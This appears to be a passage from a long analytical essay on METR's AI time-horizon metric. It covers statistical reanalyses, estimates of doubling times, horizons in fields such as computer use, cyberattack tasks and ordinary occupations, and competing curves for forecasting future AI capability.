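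The host, Daniel Filan, objected that measuring tasks by human time makes some very different ones look alike. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving a simple differential equation for someone who knows how, though far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that other benchmarks already measure expertise, such as GPQA, a set of roughly PhD-level science questions that he had worked on and that models had nearly saturated. He also admitted that METR's suite tests expertise to some extent. One of its hardest tasks, breaking a modified version of MD5 (an old algorithm for fingerprinting data), depends more on knowing the published attacks than on carrying out many steps.

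METR and Raji disagree less than it seems, because METR does not claim that the time a task takes people captures everything that makes it hard. METR needs time only to predict where AI fails. In its data, time predicts this well, but much less well when tasks lasting seconds are excluded. Rein told AXRP that METR had not tried every alternative, such as people's ratings of difficulty, and was still looking for other properties that explain why AI succeeds or fails.

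On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between the price a client paid for a job and a model's success rate. This conflicts with the idea that tasks that take people longer are harder for models, because better-paid jobs should take more hours. Thomas Kwa, who reports the result in a note for METR, does not know why it occurred. Prices may be a poorer guide to hours than Kwa assumes. If they are a good guide, the link between time and difficulty could hold for METR's tasks but not for programming in general.

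A reader of *The “Length” of “Horizons”* defended METR's trend by comparing it to scaling laws, the regular fall in a language model's prediction error as developers add data and computing power. The reader argued that lower error brought many useful abilities even though no theory explained why it should. The essay's author replied that scaling laws have more evidence behind them, and that even their implications for dates are unclear. But the essay accepts that a strange proxy can work, and gives the example of Raven's Matrices, a test of completing visual patterns that turned out to correlate with much else.

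The reader's defense is good within the range of METR's data, where the correlation between human time and difficulty for AI holds even though it is unexplained. The Shannon example does not weaken that correlation. But the lack of an explanation matters a great deal beyond that range, because nobody knows what would make the correlation continue or stop.

### Estimating difficulty from the AIs' own results

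Nguyen and Fithian set aside most of the critics' objections by assuming that METR's tasks are representative, that human time means the same thing across tasks, and that a single number can describe how hard a task is for every AI. They then check whether longer tasks are harder for AI, and whether multiplying human time by a given factor adds the same amount of difficulty at every task length.

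Their tool is item-response theory. Suppose 26 students take a test of 228 questions. The theory gives every student an ability and every question a difficulty, and it chooses all these numbers together so that they match the grid of right and wrong answers as closely as possible. A question that only the best students answer gets a high difficulty, and a student who answers such questions gets a high ability. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of a right answer is

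p = σ(α − βθ)

where α is the student's ability, θ is the question's difficulty, and β is the same for everyone. σ is the logistic function that METR also uses. With β set to 1, a student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance. If the ability is one unit higher the chance is 73%, and if it is one unit lower the chance is 27%.

Ability and difficulty scores have no natural unit. If β is 1, adding ten to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, so an ability of 3 means nothing by itself. METR's formula replaces θ with the logarithm of human time, which gives abilities in minutes but assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty.

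Nguyen and Fithian replaced that straight line with a curve. The 26 students became 26 AIs, the questions became the 228 tasks of TH1.1, and each task's difficulty became

θ = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

Here t is the human time, and f converts it into the difficulty that AIs typically have with tasks of that length. Nguyen and Fithian use the same f for every AI, a spline (a smooth curve made of short pieces joined end to end) that can rise or stay level but never fall. The family effect lets a group of similar tasks be harder or easier than their length suggests, and the task effect does the same for a single task. The model also treats repeated runs of one AI on one task as partly redundant, because they often end the same way.

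The assumption that a task has one difficulty number for every AI is probably safer for recent models than for the whole period since 2019. Filan noticed in the 2025 paper that models from GPT-4 onward tend to pass and fail the same tasks, while earlier models agree with one another much less. Rein did not know why, but thought it might be because METR tested the earliest models differently.

### The flat stretch from two to 30 minutes

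For most task lengths, Nguyen and Fithian's curve is close to METR's straight line. But it is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a three-minute one. An increase in time horizon from three minutes to 30 takes up as much height on METR's chart as an increase from 30 minutes to five hours, but it is a much smaller improvement.

If difficulty rose only a tenth as fast in the flat stretch as elsewhere, the stretch's 3.9 doublings of human time would add only as much difficulty as 0.4 doublings at other lengths. An AI that normally doubled its horizon every seven months would cross the stretch in less than three months. Its horizon would rise from two minutes to 30, while its chance of success on any particular task rose only slightly.

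Marcus and Davis chose the model that best suits their argument. GPT-4 succeeded nearly as often on 20-minute tasks as on three-minute ones, so the exact figure of four minutes for its horizon means little. Their argument is much weaker for models with horizons of several hours, because difficulty rises with task length again in that range.

A flexible curve can fit noise in the data, so Nguyen and Fithian tested theirs on tasks that were not used to fit it. They divided METR's 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curve to four, predicted the results on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. Some of their scores compare the predicted chance of success with the actual result. Others penalize a horizon estimate whenever an AI fails a task shorter than that horizon or completes a longer one. For an 80% horizon, the penalty for a failure on a shorter task is four times the penalty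 for a success on a longer one.

With three ways of weighting the tasks, this gave 12 comparisons. The full model beat the best of METR's logistic curves on all 12, and so did a simpler model with the spline but no family or task effects. The improvement is modest. For most individual AIs it is too small to distinguish from noise, and the evidence comes from pooling all 26.

Much of the gain came from GPT-4-era AIs with horizons between two and 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian single out six of these, whose estimates changed substantially, sometimes moving outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

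The spline therefore barely changes the current horizon. It also has little effect on the slope of a trend from 2019 to 2026, since the largest corrections fall in the middle. The corrections affect a trend that starts with GPT-4 more. The horizon doubles 7.5 times between GPT-4's four minutes and Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours. If GPT-4's horizon were really eight minutes, there would be 6.5 doublings, and the doubling time would be 15% longer. If it were two minutes, the doubling time would be 12% shorter.

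### A plain ability score

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities their model estimated without converting them into minutes. After they shifted and stretched the scale to line up with METR's, the abilities matched METR's published horizons with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). Their own corrected horizons match METR's less closely.

METR's method thus seems to have measured general ability on its task suite and labeled the result in minutes. An AI's ability score depends on its results on every task, so it changes little if there is a range of task lengths in the middle over which difficulty barely rises. The AI's 50% horizon is the task length at which its success rate crosses 50%, and within such a range that point can move a long way. METR's figures closely match the ability scores because a straight line roughly describes the relation between time and difficulty over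 the whole suite. They would have matched less closely if the relation had been more crooked. Nguyen and Fithian argue that if the relation does bend, the published figures should not be called time horizons, though they remain useful as measures of ability.

This mostly supports METR's trend, because equal distances on its chart correspond to nearly equal gains in ability, even where the minutes are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth, which they describe as entirely empirical. Readers can therefore rely on the chart to judge whether AI has improved steadily, even if GPT-4's horizon was not exactly four minutes.

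To forecast when AI will do a month's work, one has to convert a future level of ability into human time. The task suite that Nguyen and Fithian analyzed supports that conversion only up to about 30 hours.

### Tasks longer than 30 hours

Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why longer tasks should continue the roughly straight line. The curve could flatten again somewhere between a week and a month, or turn steep. If ability keeps rising at its present rate, the wait until AI reaches a target H from today's horizon h is

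D × s × log₂(H/h)

where D is the current doubling time and s is how much difficulty each further doubling of human time adds, compared with a doubling in the range already measured. METR's extrapolation sets s to 1. Starting from a horizon of 40 hours that doubles every 3.6 months, other values give very different waits:

| Difficulty added by each further doubling | Wait for one month of work (167 hours) | Wait for one year of work (2,000 hours) |
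|---|---|---|
| Half as much as before | 4 months | 10 months |
| The same | 7 months | 20 months |
| Twice as much | 15 months | 41 months |

A bend in the curve therefore has the same effect as an error in the slope. If s kept shrinking as tasks got longer, the horizon would grow faster than exponentially even if ability rose at a constant rate.

As tasks take humans longer, their difficulty for AI could plausibly rise more slowly or more quickly than the human time. A month of programming may consist largely of the same kinds of steps as a week of it, so the month would be only slightly harder for an AI that can notice and fix its own mistakes. But a month of research may depend on an idea that nobody has had yet, a kind of difficulty that *The “Length” of “Horizons”* argues METR's tasks leave out.

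Long time horizons are also harder to interpret. In the January 2026 note for METR, Kwa points out that most projects lasting months involve working with other people, whereas every task in METR's suite at the time was self-contained and involved no back-and-forth with a person. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole job alone. The two jobs could differ greatly in difficulty even if both take a person three years. METR's data could not show which of them the AI could do.

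METR's newer suite, TH2, has tasks well beyond 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian's method could show whether the curve bends there, unlike a fit that assumes a straight line. But the method needs human times that aren't inferred from how hard a task looks, and METR has to estimate many of the longest ones. A researcher who does not know how long a task would take may guess a higher number because it looks hard. Enough such guesses would make time and difficulty look closely related even if measured times would have shown no relation.

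## Time horizons outside software

People in other jobs can learn little from a forecast of when AI will do a month of programming unless horizons for their work are growing too. In a follow-up study in July 2025, METR applied its method to other domains and reported similar exponential trends, though the horizons differed in length. In a later note for METR, Thomas Kwa writes that horizons in mathematics were fairly close to those in software, while horizons for visual computer use, in which an AI works from what is on the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa gives poor perception as one reason.

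### How far behind computer use is

A 40- to 100-fold gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If the computer-use horizon doubles every seven months, it will reach software's current level in 37 to 47 months. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it will take 19 to 24 months.

If the gap between the software and computer-use horizons is still as large as it was in 2025, a software horizon of 40 hours would mean a computer-use horizon of between 24 minutes and an hour. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, the computer-use horizon will reach a month of work in 27 to 31 months, and the software horizon will reach it in about seven.

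This delay stays constant only if the two doubling times are equal. If computer use doubled every seven months and software every 3.6 months, software would double another 10 to 13 times before computer use reached software's present level. A forecaster therefore needs the doubling time for computer use. The gap could also close faster than any trend suggests if poor perception is the main obstacle, because one large improvement in vision might then lengthen the computer-use time horizon by several doublings at once.

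The online essay *Where's my ten minute AGI?* allows a rough check on the size of the gap using OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks. People needed a median of about 112 seconds per task, yet the best AI systems of the time completed only a little over 40% of the tasks. That suggests a 50% horizon of less than two minutes, when the best horizon in software was about an hour. But people scored only about 73%, so some tasks may have been unclear or faulty, and the real gap may have been smaller.

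Kwa's only figure for physical work is Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. GPT-5, released less than two months earlier, had a software horizon nearly 70 times as long. One model's result on one task isn't enough to calculate a doubling time, so it can't be used to predict when AI will do a day of physical work.

### Cyberattacks

Researchers have measured horizons for cyberattack tasks several times. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to five benchmarks with tasks that take humans between half a second and 25 hours. The best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and the horizon was doubling about every five months.

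Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, later ran a study with ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes the firm as putting the best models' 50% horizon at 3.2 hours.

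The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses an 80% success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system. Security experts completed over a third of the tasks under timed conditions, and AISI relies on expert estimates for the rest.

| Estimate | Horizon | Doubling time |
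|---|---|---|
| Peters, mid-2025 | 6 min at 50% | about 5 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 3.2 h at 50% | 5.7 months since 2024 |
| AISI, November 2025 | not given | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 16 min at 80% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 4.7 months since late 2024 |

The horizons in the table are not comparable with one another. The first two estimates, six minutes and 3.2 hours, differ by five doublings but were made less than a year apart, enough time for only about two doublings at Peters's own pace. Most of the difference must come from the methods. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) lists the first study's limitations, beginning with its single-shot evaluations.

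The doubling times are closer, although AISI's estimate for cyberattacks fell from eight months to 4.7 within one winter. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software horizons since late 2024, at the same 80% success rate. Over 16 months, that is 3.8 doublings for software and 3.4 for cyberattacks. Both estimates are too rough for this difference to mean much.

Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models that reached about three hours in the Lyptus study, had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's suite. By that comparison, horizons on cyberattacks would be almost two doublings behind those on METR's suite, or about 11 months at Lyptus's recent pace. Part of that gap may come from Lyptus's limit of two million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). AISI sets a similar limit of 2.5 million and has found that it holds back recent models most.

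AISI keeps the limit because without it the models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the 4.7-month trend, but AISI can't measure how far above because the longest task in its suite is 12 hours.

AISI also tests models on simulated company networks, where an attack takes many dependent steps. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one network in six of ten attempts. It also beat a second network, which no model had done before, in three of ten. The skills evidently carry over from isolated puzzles to longer operations, though nobody was defending these networks.

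None of this evidence extends the trend very far beyond software. METR's own task suite contains many hacking contests, and a program can check whether an attack worked. A better test of whether the trend extends to the wider economy would use work that only a person can judge.

### Thousands of tasks from ordinary jobs

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) ran such a test at MIT. They used GPT-4 to pick tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalog of what people do in each occupation, where a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10%. For 6,648 of these tasks, they wrote up to two concrete examples, with all the necessary information in the prompt. Five models from a pool of 41 answered each example in no more than 700 words.

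People with experience of the job then said how long the task takes and rated the answers from 1 to 9. Most tasks took people between one and ten hours. A score of 7 meant the answer was barely good enough for a manager to accept without edits, and an 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's. The models scored at least 7 on 60% of answers and at least 8 on about half.

Length made surprisingly little difference. Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve as METR, pooling all the models:

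p = σ(1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀ t)

In this equation, t is the time a human needs for the task, in minutes, and p is the chance of a score of 7 or more. The curve gives 63% for a one-hour task, 57% for a ten-hour task and 50% for a 100-hour task. Mertens and colleagues got a slope of 1.08 instead of 0.27 when they analyzed METR's data. With that slope, a 63% success rate at one hour would fall to 37% at ten hours and 17% at 100.

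A time horizon means little when the success rate falls so slowly with task length. The pooled 50% horizon is 100 hours, far longer than METR measured for any model of that period, but the 80% horizon is under three seconds. In five of the 22 occupation groups, including legal work, the fitted success rate rises slightly with task length, though the rise is not statistically significant. Nguyen and Fithian define a time horizon only where success falls as human time increases, so these five groups have no time horizon under their definition.

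The doubling time is just as misleading. Mertens and colleagues find that the length of task the best models complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, much faster than METR's trend. In their data, doubling the length of a task lowers success by only about two percentage points, so a small improvement in success counts as several doublings. From the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, success on 90-minute tasks rose from roughly 60% to 70%. If success fell with task length as steeply as it does in the curve fitted to METR's data, the same improvement would give a doubling time of about 11 months.

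The comparison with METR's trend reverses when progress is measured by success rates. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success curve and a seven-month doubling time, a 60% success rate on METR's tasks would rise to 83% in a year, whereas on the occupational tasks it rose to about 68%. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates. They project that by 2030 models will give acceptable answers to most of these tasks 88% to 97% of the time, and call this a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow.

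### Sudden or gradual gains

Mertens and colleagues consider what the two slopes mean for workers. If the curve is steep, AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at tasks of a given length to nearly always succeeding, which they call a crashing wave. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet's curve and a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, success on tasks ten times as long as the initial horizon would rise from 9% to 91% in two years. If the curve is flat, success improves slowly at all task lengths together, like a rising tide. At the pace in the survey, a 50% success rate would reach only 67% in two years.

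The study found that models released in 2025 did better than those from 2023 and 2024 by about the same amount on short and long tasks. Larger models did better than smaller ones mainly on short tasks.

This is good evidence that AI will not take over ordinary office work in order of task length, with one-hour tasks before one-day tasks, but it is weaker evidence that workers will see gradual change. Suppose AI goes from failing each task to succeeding at it with a single new model, and long tasks are as likely to change early as short ones. The average success rate would rise smoothly at every length, but the people who do any one of those tasks would see AI suddenly become able to do it. METR's agents usually pass a task on every run or fail it on every run, so this is a real possibility.

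There is also the question of why the curve is so flat. Mertens and colleagues considered several explanations:

- **Very short tasks.** Tasks that last only seconds might make METR's curve steeper, but removing them lowers the slope only from 1.08 to 0.99.
- **Errors in the human times.** Random errors flatten a curve, but a typical error would have to be 5.5-fold to explain the whole difference. METR's own estimates of task length have a typical error of about twofold.
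- **Mixing different models.** The curves for individual models are mostly no steeper than the pooled one.

They think the nature of the tasks matters more, since METR's tasks mostly have a definite right answer. But subject matter alone can't be the reason, because computer and mathematical occupations had a slope of 0.29, almost the same as the whole survey. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer result, in which price did not predict success, also suggests that length and difficulty can be only weakly connected within software.

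The format of the survey may explain more. An employee who spends 20 hours on a report may use most of them finding documents and talking to colleagues. The survey's prompt supplied that information and the model only had to write up to 700 words, so a task that is long for a person may not be long for the AI. METR's agents have to carry out the intermediate steps themselves and can fail at any of them. If this explanation is right, agents doing the whole job would show a steeper curve than the survey did, and more sudden gains.

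### Whether other fields are following software

These results could mean that AI progress in other fields is following the same trend as in software, but with a lag. They could also mean that software is a special case, because developers can train models on problems whose answers a program can check.

Mathematics and cyberattacks fit both readings, because their horizons have grown much like those in software and their results are also easy to check. Computer use fits the second reading less well. A program can often verify that a file has been renamed or a form filled in, yet AI was far behind at such tasks in 2025, so checkable results evidently aren't enough when a model can't see the screen well.

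The MIT survey provides some evidence on work that people have to judge. Success rates rose more slowly there than on METR's tasks, as one would expect if AI progress were unusually fast in software. But the raters may account for some of the difference. Open-source maintainers turned down about a third of human-written code. If the survey's raters would also turn down many good answers written by people, even large improvements in the models would raise the scores only a little.

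Models did not do unusually well on computing tasks in the survey. They gave acceptable answers on 55.6% of computer and mathematical tasks, compared with 63.9% in office and administrative support. The computing tasks were longer on average, which explains much of the gap, but even allowing for that there is no sign of an advantage. Newer models also improved by similar amounts in most groups of occupations. These results favor the first reading, but only for short written answers. The survey did not test whether models could write and debug a working program, where training on checkable problems should help most.

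Progress in software could also speed up progress elsewhere. In *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, the blogger tuesdaybornwhale describes the "coding is all you need" hypothesis, in which AI that is good enough at coding automates much of AI research, and that research then improves AI at everything else. The blogger doubts that gains in coding will carry over, because many other jobs need more context and take place in more complicated surroundings. The blogger also wants someone to test the hypothesis.

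There is now some evidence for its first half. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026, according to which AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. The second half is less certain. To make a model better at legal advice or choosing research questions, developers need a way to tell good answers from bad ones, and faster coding doesn't give them one.

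The lag calculation is therefore most useful for work such as operating a computer, where longer tasks are harder for AI and a program can often check the result. Even there, forecasters need a doubling time measured on that work. Adding five or six doublings to METR's trend would give a meaningless date for legal tasks, because task length did not predict AI's success on them in the MIT survey. A forecaster would do better to ask how quickly the share of AI answers that lawyers accept is rising from the survey's figure of about half.

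## The faster doubling since 2024

A forecast of when AI will do a month of software work needs a doubling time, and METR has published several. The longest is more than twice the shortest, depending on which models and which task suite METR used:

| Models | Suite | Doubling time | Confidence interval | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to November 2025 | TH1 | 196 days | 162–223 days | February 2028 |
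| 2023 to November 2025 | TH1 | 165 days | 129–211 days | October 2027 |
| 2023 to November 2025 | TH1.1 | 131 days | 107–161 days | June 2027 |
| 2024 to November 2025 | TH1 | 109 days | – | March 2027 |
| 2024 to November 2025 | TH1.1 | 89 days | – | January 2027 |
| Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra | TH2 | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | – | March 2027 |

The dates in the last column start from the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A one-month horizon (167 hours) is log₂(167/12) ≈ 3.8 doublings away, which takes two years at 196 days per doubling and 11 months at 89. The confidence interval for the 131-day estimate alone spans March to October 2027.

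The first five estimates come from METR's January 2026 update, and the latest model they include is Claude Opus 4.5. METR fits its trends to models that had the longest horizon when they were released, and it counted 17 of these under TH1 and 11 under TH1.1. With the old horizons for models from before 2023, TH1.1 also gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019. The last estimate comes from the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. It is longer than 89 days, but the task suite had changed, so the difference doesn't show that growth has slowed.

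Even with a doubling time of 196 days, the date in the table is almost two years earlier than METR's original forecast of late 2029, because recent models lie well above the old trend line. The choice of rate matters less when the target is closer. Starting from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, AI would reach a month of work in May 2027 at the fastest rate and in December 2027 at the slowest. For a year of work (2,000 hours), the dates would be April 2028 and November 2029.

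### Reasons to doubt the faster estimates

Short windows contain few models. METR's 2025 paper suggested that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but according to *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay from early 2026, that estimate used only six data points. The window from early 2024 to November 2025 is longer, but it contains only about seven doublings at 89 days each. If the last horizon is overestimated by a factor of two, the window contains only six doublings, and the doubling time is about 104 days. The same error in the full trend, which has more than 12 doublings, would raise the doubling time from 196 days to about 213.

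METR also chose the later start dates after noticing that recent models seemed to be improving faster. Anyone who tries several start dates on noisy data and keeps the steepest trend will tend to find an acceleration, even if none happened. METR published the trends for all of its start dates, so this criticism applies mainly to forecasters who use only the 89-day figure.

TH1.1 is not an independent check on TH1 either, because the two suites share most of their tasks. Recent models also don't explain most of the change between the suites in the post-2023 estimate. The gap between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 is about 0.8 doublings larger in TH1.1 than in TH1, and four fifths of that increase comes from GPT-4's shorter horizon in TH1.1.

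During 2024 the best models also passed through most of the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes. The best horizon rose from about nine minutes with GPT-4o in May to 39 minutes with o1 in December, doubling every 104 days. Some of that speed reflects the flat stretch rather than faster progress. The flat stretch can't explain all of it, because GPT-4 was in that stretch too, and the best horizon rose only from 5.4 to about nine minutes in the 14 months before GPT-4o.

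Overestimated human times for the longest tasks would also make growth since 2024 look too fast. This probably matters little in TH1.1, because METR's eight-hour cap on human times shortened recent horizons by less than a quarter of a doubling, which would lengthen an 89-day doubling time by only two or three days. But the cap does not correct the time for a task recorded as eight hours that really takes four, and its small effect in TH1.1 is not evidence that the error is small in TH2, where the best models' horizons depend on much longer tasks.

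### A single jump or a faster pace

The speed-up roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. A new training method could raise time horizons once without changing how fast they grow afterward, or it could make them grow faster for as long as developers can keep scaling the method up.

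The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considered the first possibility soon after GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Progress in 2025 was therefore about 50% faster than usual by this measure, but the data also fit a single jump when OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, followed by growth close to the old average. Greenblatt had thought much larger reinforcement-learning runs might bring an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5 reached only a little over two hours. Greenblatt therefore expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years, with horizons of two work weeks around the start of 2028.

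The jump is visible in the doubling times between pairs of models, calculated from METR's published horizons:

| Period | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 211 days | 174 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 (April 2025) | 68 days | 50 days |
| o3 to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 137 days | 158 days |

The middle row covers just 51 days and two noisy horizons, so its exact values mean little. The last row is more useful, and shows that after o3 the doubling time on both suites was shorter than 196 days but much longer than 89. A forecaster who extends the 89-day trend assumes that jumps like o3's will keep happening.

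*METR Time Horizons* gives a reason to expect a temporary change of slope instead. Reinforcement learning began as a tiny share of the computing used in training, so developers could increase it tenfold with little effect on the total. Suppose that pretraining, in which a model learns from text, takes 100 units of computing and reinforcement learning takes one. Two tenfold increases in reinforcement learning raise the total from 101 units to 200. A third raises it to 1,100. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole computing budget, which has grown three- to fourfold a year.

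Some developers may have reached the compute-intensive stage of reinforcement learning early. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning took about 10% as much computing as pretraining for o3, and 10% to 100% as much for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025.

The essay predicted that growth would start slowing in 2026 and return to one doubling every seven months in 2027. It predicts the same slowdown if Ord is right that recent gains came mainly from letting models use more computing power while they work. But models would keep the gains they had already made. Two years at 3.5 months per doubling give 6.9 doublings instead of 3.4, which leaves horizons about ten times longer than on the old trend. Someone who expects a slowdown should therefore use a longer doubling time but start from the current horizon, not from the old trend.

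Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also attributes part of the faster progress to reinforcement learning, which made AI easier to improve without more research effort. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* offers some support. It covers 43 benchmarks on which models had to answer without a chain of thought, the written reasoning that normally comes before an answer. Under that restriction, GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes, and horizons had doubled only about once a year since 2019. Much of the growth on METR's chart must therefore depend on models working through a task in steps. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the whole speed-up, because the benchmarks differ from METR's tasks, and METR's agents could already work in steps before o1.

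### Evidence from other benchmarks

Epoch AI tested whether the pace of progress had changed on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using the models that set a new record among 149 released from December 2021 to December 2025. Two connected lines fit the records better than one, with the best score rising by about eight points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterward. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration in METR's time horizons, about 40% from October 2024.

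Epoch AI's April 2024 date for the start of the faster trend may be an artifact of its method, which required the two trend lines to meet. If scores jumped in September, when the first reasoning models came out, the fitted line would have to start bending earlier to reach the higher scores. Reasoning models could therefore still be the cause, even though they arrived five months after the estimated date.

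In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI dropped that requirement for some of its curves. It also dealt better with the problem of choosing a start date after seeing the data. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early results, used each to predict the scores of later models, and repeated this as it added more data. A curve that bends only to follow noise should predict badly. For the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. The reasoning models started higher, and their line was two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

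Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score rises by 14 points a year for reasoning models and six for other models. When the first reasoning models came out, their trend line was about 4.7 points above that of the other models, or roughly nine months of progress at the non-reasoning models' pace. The ECI therefore shows both a jump and faster growth, whereas Greenblatt explained METR's data with little more than a jump.

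The ECI's acceleration removes some of the doubts about METR's suite. The ECI doesn't use human completion times, so bad estimates for long tasks can't have caused it to accelerate. The flat stretch between two and 30 minutes can't have caused the acceleration either, and a few unusual tasks have much less influence on an index built from many benchmarks. But the index isn't measured in hours, so an increase in it can't show whether the horizon doubles every 89 days or every 131.

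The ECI also doesn't answer the objection that developers train for this kind of test, since all three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics. Epoch AI's fourth measure, based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code for each WeirdML problem and can't use outside tools, a setup that developers have not focused on in training. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. Still, the result is what one would expect if reinforcement learning had sped up progress mainly on the kinds of work developers trained for.

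### How the explanations fit the models of 2026

Claude Opus 4.6 was the first test of Greenblatt's forecast. The horizon rose from two hours for o3 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, doubling about every 115 days, much faster than the 170 days Greenblatt expected. On METR's private tasks alone, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of seven hours and 11 minutes, and the doubling time was about 160 days, close to Greenblatt's forecast. Four public research tasks account for most of the difference, so whether growth after o3 looks faster than expected depends on whether those tasks are included.

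A reader of *METR Time Horizons* said that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon lay on a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2, with no new jump. But Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time, though only four reliably.

Greenblatt's forecast looked too slow by November 2026, when METR reported a horizon of roughly one work week. The forecast was two work weeks at the start of 2028, with a doubling every 170 days, which implies one work week in July 2027, about eight months later than METR reported it. TH2 may favor AI more than an extended TH1 would have, but it would have to make horizons look about 2.6 times as long to explain the whole gap.

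The slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted has not clearly appeared either. The best ECI score rose by 12.4 points in the year to December 2025, when GPT-5.2 Pro came out, and by another 7.4 in the six months to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The rate therefore increased slightly, from 13 points a year to 15. None of the models that Epoch AI lists between then and mid-August beat Claude Fable 5. Including those two months lowers the rate for 2026 to 11 points a year, which is still nearly twice the rate before reasoning models.

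METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months is almost the same as the 3.5 months that the essay treated as temporary. But a single rate fitted to many models can hide a slowdown among the newest ones. An increase from 12 hours in February to 40 in November is 1.7 doublings, at about five and a half months each. That would be a marked slowdown if the two horizons were comparable, but they come from different task suites and the first is very uncertain. Naam found slow growth in OpenAI's internal data, but for delegated work rather than tidy tasks. The essay predicted that the slowdown would be complete only in 2027, so the prediction could still come true.

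Progress in Anthropic's models seems to have sped up again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to the blogger Mowshowitz's summary of the result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval from 1.3 to three times.

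dprkay (2026) redrew METR's time-horizon chart in *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of notes on LessWrong, and suspects a large jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a smaller acceleration. METR had argued against a jump alone, but dprkay found that a jump fits well if the later slope is also 1.63 times the earlier one. A slope 1.63 times as steep would shorten a doubling time of 131 days to about 80 days, while a slope twice as steep would shorten it to about 65. Whether either pace can last depends partly on how much of it comes from AI speeding up AI research.

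## Whether growth stays exponential beyond the data

Every doubling time METR has published, including the recent ones of three to four months, is calculated from models that already exist. A forecast assumes that later models will follow the same exponential trend. Horizons could also level off or double faster and faster, and the measurements so far fit all three possibilities.

### Three curves through the same points

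Let h be the horizon at date d. Under exponential growth, the horizon doubles in every period of length D:

h = h₀ × 2^(d/D)

Under S-shaped (logistic) growth, it approaches a ceiling L:

h = L / (1 + e^(−r(d − m)))

Far below the ceiling, this curve is almost identical to exponential growth at rate r. The horizon reaches half of L at the turning point, date m. After that, it gains fewer hours each month than the month before.

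One form of faster-than-exponential growth is

h = A / (Z − d)^n

where the horizon becomes infinite at date Z. Each doubling uses up a fixed fraction of the time left until Z, so each is shorter than the one before. If n is 1, the curve is a hyperbola and the fraction is one half. If n is 6.6, the fraction is a tenth.

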